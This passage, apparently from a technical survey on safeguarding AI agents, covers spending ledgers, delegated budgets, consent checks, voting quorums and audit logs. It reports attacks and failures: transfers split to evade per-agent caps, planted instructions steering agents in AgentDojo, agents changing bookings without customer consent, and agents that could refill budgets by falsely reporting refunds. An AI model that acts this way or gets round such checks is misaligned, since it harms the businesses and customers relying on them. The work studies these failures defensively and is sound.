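The figure of 48 is so high mostly because the number of agents and the losses both grew twentyfold while the limit stayed at $250,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably set a higher limit. Still, separate caps place no useful limit on the total. Dividing the limit equally among the fifty agents would also work badly, because each would get $5,000, less than the charge for one ordinary order.

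The simulation also included an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass each agent's cap. With separate caps, the whole sum went out. The ledger stopped the transfer after $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the orders. This exceeded the ledger's $250,000 limit because the ledger charged only about 52% of each order's value against it. If nobody could recover the stolen money, the correct charge would be 100%, and no more than $250,000 could leave.

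Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Final losses were 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data instantly and 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 steps late. A halt system that waits for evidence of harm has the same weakness, because the agents have already placed their orders by then.

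### The cost in refused work

When the budget equalled the company's limit, all routine orders placed before the alert went through, but only 14% of those prompted by the alert did. Many of the refused orders may have been worth placing, since prices really were rising. Once the burst of orders had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait for the next period.

A budget of half the company's limit still let 93% of routine orders through. Doubling the budget to twice the limit admitted more of the burst, but losses then exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs. A full ledger loses 0.48 of its budget on average, so the doubled budget brings the average loss to 0.96 of the limit, and a run with slightly higher losses than average exceeds it.

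Nested ledgers help contain the disruption. When one workflow misbehaved and used up a single shared budget, another completed only 48% of its work. Limiting the first workflow to 60% of the budget raised the second's completion rate to 89%. The company can also let a person approve exceptions. Allowing up to 50 per period let 93% of the orders after the burst go through, but added $75,000 of exposure. The ledger records that sum separately as a risk someone chose to take, but the company still bears it.

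An attacker who can't steal any more could still use up the budget to stop everyone else's work. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget makes this harder. The limit also cut the value moved in the splitting attack from $459,000 to $200,000, even with 40 agents colluding.

### Wrong prices and shared causes

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget, but real losses stay within it only if the charges are accurate. In the simulation, errors in the charges add up quickly.

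| Error in the charges | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges set at half the correct value | 32% |
| Colluding agents' transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| The alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the ledger corrects its prices after 5 steps | 39% |

When the correct price is uncertain, it is safer to set it too high than too low, because the company would soon notice overcharging, while undercharging gives no warning. At four times the correct price, the agents completed only 5% of the value they proposed. With correct prices, the ledger let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value when some actions were refundable and others final. This advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the actions became more alike.

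The drop in recovery is the most worrying case because nobody has made a false statement. When many customers try to cancel at once, a supplier may stop accepting cancellations. The average loss on a $15,000 order then rises to $11,250, well above the charge of $7,800. If all 32 orders came during such a burst, the company would lose about $360,000. Correcting the prices helped only if it happened almost immediately, and made no difference after a delay of ten steps.

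Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo to find out whether agents act together. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which outside effects an agent caused, which is unsurprising when several agents attempt the same task. The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents had different tasks, yet one planted instruction led, on average, to the same outside effect in 84% of the runs that shared it. This supports the idea of shared triggers, but the recordings don't show whether the resulting losses would also be harder to recover.

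A percentile can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action costs nothing 97% of the time and $1 million the other 3%. Its 95th percentile cost is zero, so the ledger would allow it without limit. Its expected shortfall, the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, is $600,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say their design doesn't depend on percentiles, and expected shortfall is clearly the better choice for actions like this. They also suggest separate budgets for harms that have no agreed price, such as leaked customer records.

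All these results come from a simulation in which the designers knew the true distribution of losses. A real company would have to estimate it, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing the central open problem.

### Delaying and reversing actions

A company can lower the charge by making an action easier to undo. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described one method, the *saga*, in 1987. It divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. To send a replacement kettle, for example, the shop might set aside the stock, take payment for express delivery and book a courier. If the booking fails, the software works backwards, refunding the payment and then releasing the stock.

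Compensation rarely undoes an action completely. The courier may keep a cancellation fee, and no later action can make a customer forget someone else's address after reading it in an email. Whatever remains after compensation counts against the irreversibility budget.

A delay allows an action to be stopped before it causes harm. The shop could hold each refund for an hour, during which a check or a member of staff can cancel it. The gateway should count each refund against the budget as soon as the agent requests it. Otherwise the agents could queue refunds worth far more than the budget and have them all go out together. A hold also gives an interruption time to take effect. If halting a job takes 35 seconds, a one-minute hold is long enough, provided the payment service checks that the job still has permission before releasing its money.

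Customers have to wait longer, and some actions, such as a purchase meant to beat a price rise, lose their value if delayed. The ledger must also release a charge only after a bank or supplier confirms the reversal. Otherwise, an agent could keep refilling its own budget by reporting false refunds. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation left out refunds, so it probably overstates how much work a real ledger would block.

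### Budgets for delegated work

An agent that gives part of its task to another also has to pass on part of its authority. In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, each session has a budget with six ceilings, which limit:

- how many times agents can pass the work on,
- the total reach of possible damage,
- the number of irreversible effects,
- the sensitivity of the data,
- the combining of actions across different domains, and
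- the cost of computation.

The ceilings can only fall as work passes from one agent to the next. Muruaga proves that an agent can therefore never reach more resources than the agent above it:

reach(child) ⊆ reach(parent)

The proof requires the child's damage count to start at the parent's current count. Suppose the parent has a damage ceiling of 1.0 and has already caused 0.7. If a child with a lower ceiling of 0.8 starts its count at zero, it can cause 0.8 of damage, even though the parent had only 0.3 left. If the child's count starts at 0.7, it can cause at most 0.1.

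The theorem covers a single chain of agents. A parent that starts several children at once must also keep a shared count or divide what remains among them. Otherwise, each child could use the same 0.1.

Muruaga's system also checks whether an action fits the user's stated task and whether it forms a forbidden combination with earlier actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending an outside email. In two settings with 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, the system lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points. These reductions are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the budget contributed.

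Agents already overspend on ordinary computing. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets between 2023 and 2026, taken from public bug reports for 21 software frameworks. An agent stuck in a loop may spend only a few cents on each retry but run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur in independent projects but not how common they are.

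Eleven of the catalogue's entries involve a race between sub-agents. For example, a parent agent with $10 left might start five sub-agents. Each checks the balance, sees $10 and makes a $4 call, so together they spend $20. In Khan's test, an unprotected program exceeded its cap in all 30 runs. Three protected versions never exceeded it, including one with an ordinary counter that only one sub-agent could use at a time.

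Khan also wrote a budget library in the programming language Rust, which can treat a value as something a program may use only once. If a programmer tries to copy a budget, or spend it after handing it on, the program won't compile. The program still enforces the cap by simple subtraction as it runs, and for a single agent a four-line counter in Python worked just as well. The advantage of Rust is that the compiler catches these mistakes even if the programmer forgets to guard against them.

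The cost of a call is hard to know in advance because it depends on the length of the answer. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. A business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would spend $500 but tie up as much as $3,000. A more exact method nearly removes this excess but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Reasoning models are a bigger problem for Khan's cap, which may not hold because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length doesn't cover. The business therefore also needs a limit on reasoning at the provider.

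### A split that enlarged the budget

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that combines a state machine with budgets for tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), tool calls and dollars. In its example, a refund agent may use up to 50,000 tokens and ten tool calls, and a person must approve each refund. When one agent hands work to another, the library transfers part of the first agent's budget, so an agent that has ten calls and gives away four keeps six.

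Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with ten calls could give a child −5 calls and end up with 10 − (−5) = 15. The same version let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more.

In the first fault, the parent's 15 and the child's −5 still add up to the original ten, so a test that checked only the total would have passed. For a split to be safe, the shares must add up to the original and neither can be negative. Concordat is only about 850 lines long, but its budget code belongs to the trusted part.

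### Consent and signed mandates

A budget limits how much an agent can commit, but it doesn't ensure that the owner wanted the commitment. Airlines, for example, may require a customer's explicit "yes" before an agent changes a booking. Sikaroudi tested this rule on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, with simulated customers who at first refused to confirm and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking".

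The standard agent, which had the rule only in its prompt, changed bookings without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. Concordat's agent never did, because it could not use the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contained a "yes". Sikaroudi used the same test for "yes" to unlock the tools and to score the agents, so the design guaranteed this result.

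In the first set of runs with Haiku, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks. Eight of those tasks still received full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. With cooperative customers, the same agent followed the confirmation rule in all 50 tasks.

Enforcing the rule had little effect on how often the agent completed its tasks. With Haiku, Concordat's agent completed 105 of 128 runs and the standard agent completed 112. In most of the runs that only the standard agent completed, Concordat's agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions to ask again. In the later test with GPT-4.1, Concordat's agent completed 22 tasks and the standard agent completed 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

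Looking for the word "yes" is a crude test of consent because it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button instead. A signed payment mandate goes further by recording exactly what the user agreed to. Google published a design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the user is present, they sign the final basket and price. If the agent will shop alone, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as "one kettle, at most $60, before Friday".

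The signature depends on a secret key that the agent doesn't have. If text on a web page leads the agent to change $60 to $600, the signature no longer matches and the payment service can reject the request. The service can compare the payment with the signed terms without having to judge whether the agent was honest or confused.

A mandate limits an agent only as precisely as it is worded, so an agent with permission to spend $60 on a kettle can still choose a bad one. A user who signs a mandate without reading it has given little real consent. Copying a mandate also doesn't invalidate its signature. If the agent presents the same mandate to two shops, both can verify it, so the payment service still needs a shared record of which mandates the agent has already used.

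## Redundancy: several versions, votes and shared failures

A spending cap limits how much the refund agent can lose through bad decisions, but it doesn't make the decisions any better. To catch more mistakes, the shop could have several checkers examine each refund and follow the majority. This is a form of redundancy, in which several components do the same job so that the system still works if one of them fails. (The backup controllers in aircraft and vehicles are redundant too, but there a simple backup takes over from a complex controller instead of voting with it.)

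The main threat to redundancy is common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent components fail together because they share a weakness.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each of three checkers is wrong about a refund with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two checkers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(majority wrong) = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

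If each checker is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8% of the time.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a simple way to add shared failures. With probability ρ, all the voters get the same outcome, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise they are independent. The formula becomes:

P(majority wrong) = ρε + (1 − ρ)[3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³]

With a 30% chance of a shared outcome, the majority is wrong 3% + 0.7 × 2.8% ≈ 5.0% of the time. Each checker is still wrong 10% of the time, so the shop wouldn't notice the difference by testing them one at a time.

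| Checkers | Majority wrong if independent | Majority wrong with 30% shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.0% |

Adding checkers reduces only the part of the error rate that comes from independent mistakes. When all the checkers share the same outcome, a hundred of them are wrong as often as one, so the overall error rate can't fall below ρε, which is 3% here.

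The shop could instead require all three checkers to approve. Suppose each has a 10% chance of approving a wrong refund and a 10% chance of refusing a right one. If their errors are independent, the shop pays 0.1% of wrong refunds but refuses 27% of right ones. With 30% shared outcomes, it pays 3.1% of wrong refunds and still refuses 22% of right ones.

### Hard cases and large panels

Shared failures are usually a matter of degree, with some cases harder than others for every checker. Anchan and Sen prove that a very large panel gets a case wrong when each checker is more likely to be wrong than right on it, and gets it right when each is more likely to be right.

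This makes the benefit of a large panel hard to predict. In both of the following examples, each checker is wrong 10% of the time overall and the correlation between any two checkers' errors is 0.3:

- Each checker is wrong 37% of the time on 27% of refunds, and never wrong on the rest. A large enough panel gets almost everything right.
- Each checker is wrong slightly more than half the time on 14% of refunds, and about 3% of the time on the rest. A large panel gets nearly all of that 14% wrong, so it does worse than a single checker.

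A shop that measured only the average error rate and the correlation between pairs couldn't tell these situations apart.

### N-version programming

Redundancy has a good record in hardware, where parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't automatically carry over to software, which fails because of design faults. A second copy of a program has the same faults as the first.

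In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the system runs all of them, and a vote determines the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

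Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Their result therefore doesn't show that voting is useless.

Engineers can't calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its versions, because that assumes the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for extremely reliable systems. As with neural networks in aircraft, the failures are too rare to measure with any practical amount of testing.

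### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

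These totals make the programs look more independent than they were. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 shared failures, when fewer than three would be expected under independence.

Most of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through the three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, especially if they lie almost in a line. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. These programs came from different tools and were written in different languages.

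If three of those 18 programs failed independently, their majority vote would be wrong about once in two million inputs. In fact, it was wrong 419 times in one million.

Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs (27) to 68% of groups (11,844).

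The failures were therefore far from independent, yet redundancy was useful. Of the 5,452 groups of three that failed, 5,406 did so because at least two members had the circle fault. In most other groups, two correct programs outvoted a faulty one. A vote is right if most of the voters are right about each input, which is a much weaker condition than independence. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a vote among all of them would have been right on every input.

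The drop from 387 to 131 makes voting look better than it was, because the worst program alone contributes 218 of the 387. Removing that program would have lowered the average to 173, so voting still did better, but by a smaller margin. A developer who had tested every program against a correct reference could also have picked one of the 27 programs that never failed.

Developers often have no such reference, and short tests can miss rare faults. A program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Running several versions protects developers against happening to choose a bad one, and they can investigate the inputs on which the versions disagree. However, the experiment covers only one specification, and voting can't correct an error in the specification that every version follows.

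### Smaller gains in other tests

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming-contest problems. They generated programs with twelve models, five languages and three prompting styles, and discarded those that failed three basic tests. Of the remaining programs, 88% solved their problem completely. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

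Those increases are less than half of what would have been possible if failures were independent. The table shows how much of that possible gain groups of three achieved when their members were alike or mixed in one respect.

| What varied | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. But no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

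Voting cut errors by about a quarter here and by two thirds in the interceptor experiment. The difference is probably due to the mix of programs. More than half of the interceptor programs were perfect and one was terrible, so the good programs could easily outvote the bad ones.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows. Programs that fail differently can still share a mistake. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

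These results cast doubt on designs that vote among several runs of one model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for instance, assumes that runs with different random seeds fail independently, although it also considers what happens if they don't. In the programming tests, groups from a single model achieved only about a quarter of the gain that independent failures would allow.

Votes on written text have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth using the formula

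effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges is worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

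The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because Kohli identified the best judge only after seeing the results. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors are arguable.

### Quorums that approve actions

Some designs use votes to decide whether an agent may act. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a group of different models reviews each change to a company's cloud systems before it takes effect. The number of approvals required, called a quorum, depends on how risky the change is. A separate gate carries out the approved changes.

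He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, calculate how many approvals such a system needs. They distinguish malicious reviewers from honest ones that follow the voting rules but make a mistake. Suppose there are N reviewers, of which at most f are malicious. At most e honest reviewers will wrongly approve the same bad action, and at most u honest reviewers will fail to approve a good one. The required number of approvals, q, must satisfy three conditions:

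- q > f + e, so that a bad action can't pass.
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting actions can't both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good action can pass even if the malicious reviewers withhold their votes.

He and Yu illustrate this with seven hypothetical reviewers, one of which may be malicious. If all seven run the same model, with e = 5 and u = 2, the threshold must be seven approvals to block bad actions, but a good action is guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. With a more varied group, where e = 2 and u = 1, a threshold of exactly five works.

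A real company would have to estimate e and u by testing its reviewers on similar actions, and repeat the tests whenever a model or its tools changed. A few hundred tests couldn't show that a dangerous mistake happens less often than once in a million decisions.

He and Yu also prove that agreement alone can't guarantee that an action is valid. The system needs some other basis for trust, such as a reliable check, independent evidence or a proven limit on shared mistakes. For the refund agent, the gateway must still compare the refund with the purchase price, even when the versions have voted.

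### Several reviewers, one witness

Using different models doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. Suppose three models review a refund using the same order record, which wrongly lists a $30 kettle at $900. All three can reason correctly and still approve a $900 refund, and their agreement doesn't confirm the price because they all took it from the same record.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this weakness by the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. In this example the number is one, even if each model uses a different program to look up the order, as long as all the programs read the same database. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required doesn't help, because the reviewers who saw the false record can still approve the refund by themselves.

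The shop needs its reviewers to use separate sources. One reviewer could read the order database, another the card company's payment record, and a third the bank statement. If the shop requires two approvals, a false price in the database misleads only one reviewer, and the other two can refuse.

He and Yu simulated this choice for three reviewers, any two of whom could approve an action. One piece of evidence was false in every run.

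| Models | Evidence | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | 97.3% |
| Different | Shared | 96.8% |
| Same | Separate | 6.7% |
| Different | Separate | 6.7% |

The simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on real models, because its reviewers were random processes with preset error rates. This comparison also left out faults that affect a whole model family, so mixing models had little chance to help. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) provides some evidence from real models. In its tests on payment approvals, a rule that counted sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

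### Votes on actions

A vote is most meaningful when the question has one right answer, such as whether a refund matches the amount paid. Zanolini distinguishes such factual checks from judgements on which competent reviewers can disagree, such as whether a loyal customer deserves a goodwill payment. A split vote on a judgement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has made a mistake.

Voting can also fail when agents propose their own actions, because they may each propose a different acceptable action, leaving none with a majority. For a broken kettle, one agent might propose a refund, another a replacement and a third store credit. If the agents voted on each remedy separately and each supported only its own, all three would lose by two votes to one. The customer would get nothing, which no agent had proposed.

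Averaging can be worse for physical actions. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average of their commands may lead straight into it.

He and Yu avoid these problems in their quorum formulas by having every reviewer vote on one fixed proposal, with the same evidence and description of the current situation. If agents write their own proposals, the designer needs a rule for which ones count as the same action. Two refunds with differently worded messages may be equivalent, but a $30 refund to the original card is not equivalent to a $30 refund to a new account. If the rule compared only the amounts, votes for an honest refund could help approve a theft.

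An approval can also go out of date, so the payment system still needs its check for an earlier refund.

### Several agents or one

Each extra vote uses computing power that a single agent could use for longer reasoning. Anchan and Sen compare N separate attempts with a single attempt that has N times the budget. With a large enough budget, voting is more accurate if its error rate levels off at a lower value than the single agent's.

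In the 30% example, the error rate from voting levels off at 3%. With a large enough budget, voting therefore beats a single agent that thinks for longer if that agent's error rate levels off at 5%, but loses if it levels off at 2%. With a small budget, the actual error rates have to be compared directly. For example, three votes with an error rate of 5.0% are worse than one agent that reaches 4% with three times as much thinking.

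Developers have to measure how both a single model and a group perform on their own task. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the strongest single model before building a group, and Kohli's results support this. Groups may also lose some of their advantage if reviewers check less carefully when others are checking too.

Extra agents can also help without voting, by shortening the text each one has to keep track of. A model may become less accurate as that text grows, but some information may be lost when the work is handed to a fresh agent. Anchan and Sen measured both effects for one model reconciling a financial ledger. They predicted that switching to a new agent every five steps would begin to help on tasks of about ten steps. Switching did better than using a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test shorter tasks.

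Most refund requests are short, so the shop would gain little from dividing them this way or adding more copies of the same model. Comparing the amount with the card company's record would probably cost the shop less than another model's vote, and it could catch an error in the order database that every copy would miss.

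## Records that show which part decided what

Some wrong refunds will get past every cap and checker. When one does, the shop needs to know which module proposed it, who or what approved it, under whose authority and on what evidence. Here, an agent is accountable if someone can answer those questions from its records without relying on the agent's own explanation.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) turns this into a property a program can check. For every action in the log, an auditor must be able to determine which rules applied, where the software evaluated them, what the outcome was and how the system responded. Besanson's prototype checker compares a log with the declared rules, so it can find a missing check but not a missing rule. For example, if nobody wrote a rule against refunds to new accounts, a log full of such refunds would pass.

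### One refund in the log

Suppose a customer returns a faulty $80 coffee machine, and refunds above $50 need a person's approval. The gateway might write this entry:

| Field | Content | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 20,418, 3 December, 14:06:31 | When the gateway decided |
| Agent and version | Refund planner 3.2, with its model and prompt versions | Which module proposed the refund |
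| Proposed action | Pay $80 to the original card for order 5530 | What it proposed |
| Evidence | Order record: $80 paid. Reading module: item faulty. Link to the customer's message | What the decision relied on |
| Rules applied | Refund must not exceed the price; refunds above $50 need approval | Which checks ran |
| Approver | Shift manager, who may approve up to $200 | Who approved it, with what authority |
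| Result | Approved and sent to the payment service | What the gateway did |
| Previous hash | 7c1e… | Which entry came before |

Compliance guidance that Jing reviews lists similar fields and recommends creating the record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it later. The gateway should write the entry itself, because the agent could misreport what it did. The gateway should also record the approval before the payment goes out and add a second entry when the payment service confirms. If the software crashes between the two entries, the log contains an approval without a confirmation, and staff know which payment to check.

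The approver field must not name someone who made no decision. In Jing's system, a request that nobody answers in time counts as refused, and the log does not list anyone as having refused it.

When one module passes work to another, the new entry should also point to the entry for the original request. The log then forms a tree that leads back to the customer. Besanson includes such trees because responsibility otherwise becomes harder to trace with each handoff between agents.

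### What a hash chain proves

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing the data even slightly gives a completely different string, and designers choose functions for which finding two inputs with the same string is impractical. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If a dishonest employee changes the $80 in entry 20,418 to $60, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 20,419. The employee could update the copy, but then entry 20,419's own hash wouldn't match the copy in entry 20,420, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with access to the whole file could recompute every hash in seconds, so the shop has to keep a recent hash where that person can't reach it, for example by sending one to its accountant every evening.

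The accountant's copy can then show that the earlier entries and their order haven't changed since that evening, but not that the entries were true. If the reading module wrongly reported a fault, the chain preserves the wrong report. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, and someone could still delete the entries written since the accountant's last copy.

Customers may have a legal right to have the shop delete their messages, and deleting a message from the log would break the hash chain. The shop can avoid this by storing each message outside the log and putting only its hash in the log.

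### Records that disappear

Jing's log was complete when the system handled one action at a time. When several processes wrote to it at once, it lost 9.66% of its records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, without an error message. Twelve lines were also incomplete.

Jing fixed this with a lock that lets only one process write at a time and forces each entry onto the disk. No records disappeared in five repeated tests with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. Programs reading the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

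A hash chain might not reveal such lost entries. Two processes could read the same previous hash, and if one's entry then overwrote the other's, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. Comparing the log with the bank statement is a better test, because every payment should have an entry. The gateway can also hold each payment until the log confirms that it has stored the approval.

Faults can go unnoticed even when records are complete. The bug that let an agent reuse an old approval appeared in Jing's log only as an ordinary approved action. Another bug made the gate refuse two kinds of request every time, which looked like caution.

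### Finding the module that caused a failure

One argument for dividing an agent into modules is that faults should be easier to find. A good log identifies the module that produced each output, but finding the module that caused a failure is harder because a mistake can pass through several modules before it has any visible effect.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they look for the earliest such mistake. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy by an automatic method was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2%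 for the exact step.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces the error along those links. On the same 184 runs, its best version identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time.

The highest scores come from errors that researchers planted. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor to the first benchmark, has 12,326 runs with planted errors. Three other papers also tested both planted and natural failures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on a language model's internal signals, while *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simple statistics about words and letter sequences. *VERSE* (2026) tested an automated supervisor on its own set of planted faults. The table shows how often each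 method identified the exact step.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 91.4% | 27.0% to 45.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| *VERSE* | 36.9% | 22.6% |

Every method did worse on natural failures, though these come from different benchmarks, so the last column doesn't rank the methods. Part of the reason is the length of the runs. The text runs in Who&When Pro average about six records, and Jin and colleagues found that a random guess was right 26% of the time. Duan and colleagues' natural failures averaged 27 steps. Planted errors may also have recognisable wording, which would explain why word statistics work so well on them. A shop investigating a real refund should expect accuracy closer to the last column.

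### What to record, and whom to hold responsible

Recording each module's input as well as its output makes it much easier to find which module caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records. Given only the modules' outputs, their method identified the right module in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the inputs and the system's configuration added, it identified the module in 66% and the step in 30%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the accuracy for steps to 33%. In these tests, the method was given the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

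Chen and colleagues also define responsibility differently. If a later module was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they hold that module responsible, because the run could still have recovered. Suppose the reading module reports an $80 price as $800 and a checker approves the refund. Zhang and colleagues would attribute the failure to the reading module, and Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the checker. A log can record what both modules did, but the shop has to decide in advance which one is responsible for getting the price right.

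There is only weak evidence that dividing an agent into parts makes it easier to trace a failure to the part responsible. Two of Chen and colleagues' three systems were teams of agents, and the third was a single agent with separate planning and tool-use functions. Their method identified the right component in 67% of failures for each team and 64% for the single agent, but the systems did different tasks, so this comparison can't show whether division helps.

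In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) explain that dividing work among agents can make the cause harder to find, because related steps may be far apart in the log and agents repeat or paraphrase one another's text. But handoffs between agents also leave links, which Luo and colleagues trace backwards from the final result. In their four main tests, their method was slightly more accurate than the best alternative and processed 66% to 90% less text. Well-recorded handoffs therefore help, but none of these studies gave the same tasks to divided and undivided agents and compared how easily people could find the cause.

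Some failures have no decisive step, meaning a step that puts the goal out of reach. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found such a step in only 66 (11.1%). In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. The benchmark labels that point as the decisive step, so a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of runs.

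The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varied from 0% to 87%, depending on the agent and the task. If the refund agent never pays a customer who deserves a refund, the log may not contain a single entry that staff can identify as the mistake.

Staff also have to notice that a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares an agent's internal signals with those from successful runs. When 5% of all runs failed and the monitor was set to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alerts were for real failures. They recommend using it to choose which runs people review first.

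### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Each module can do its own job correctly while nobody checks the combined result. Psychologists call a similar problem among people *diffusion of responsibility*, where each bystander to an emergency leaves it to the others to help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by giving the same work to one agent and to a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers).

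In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

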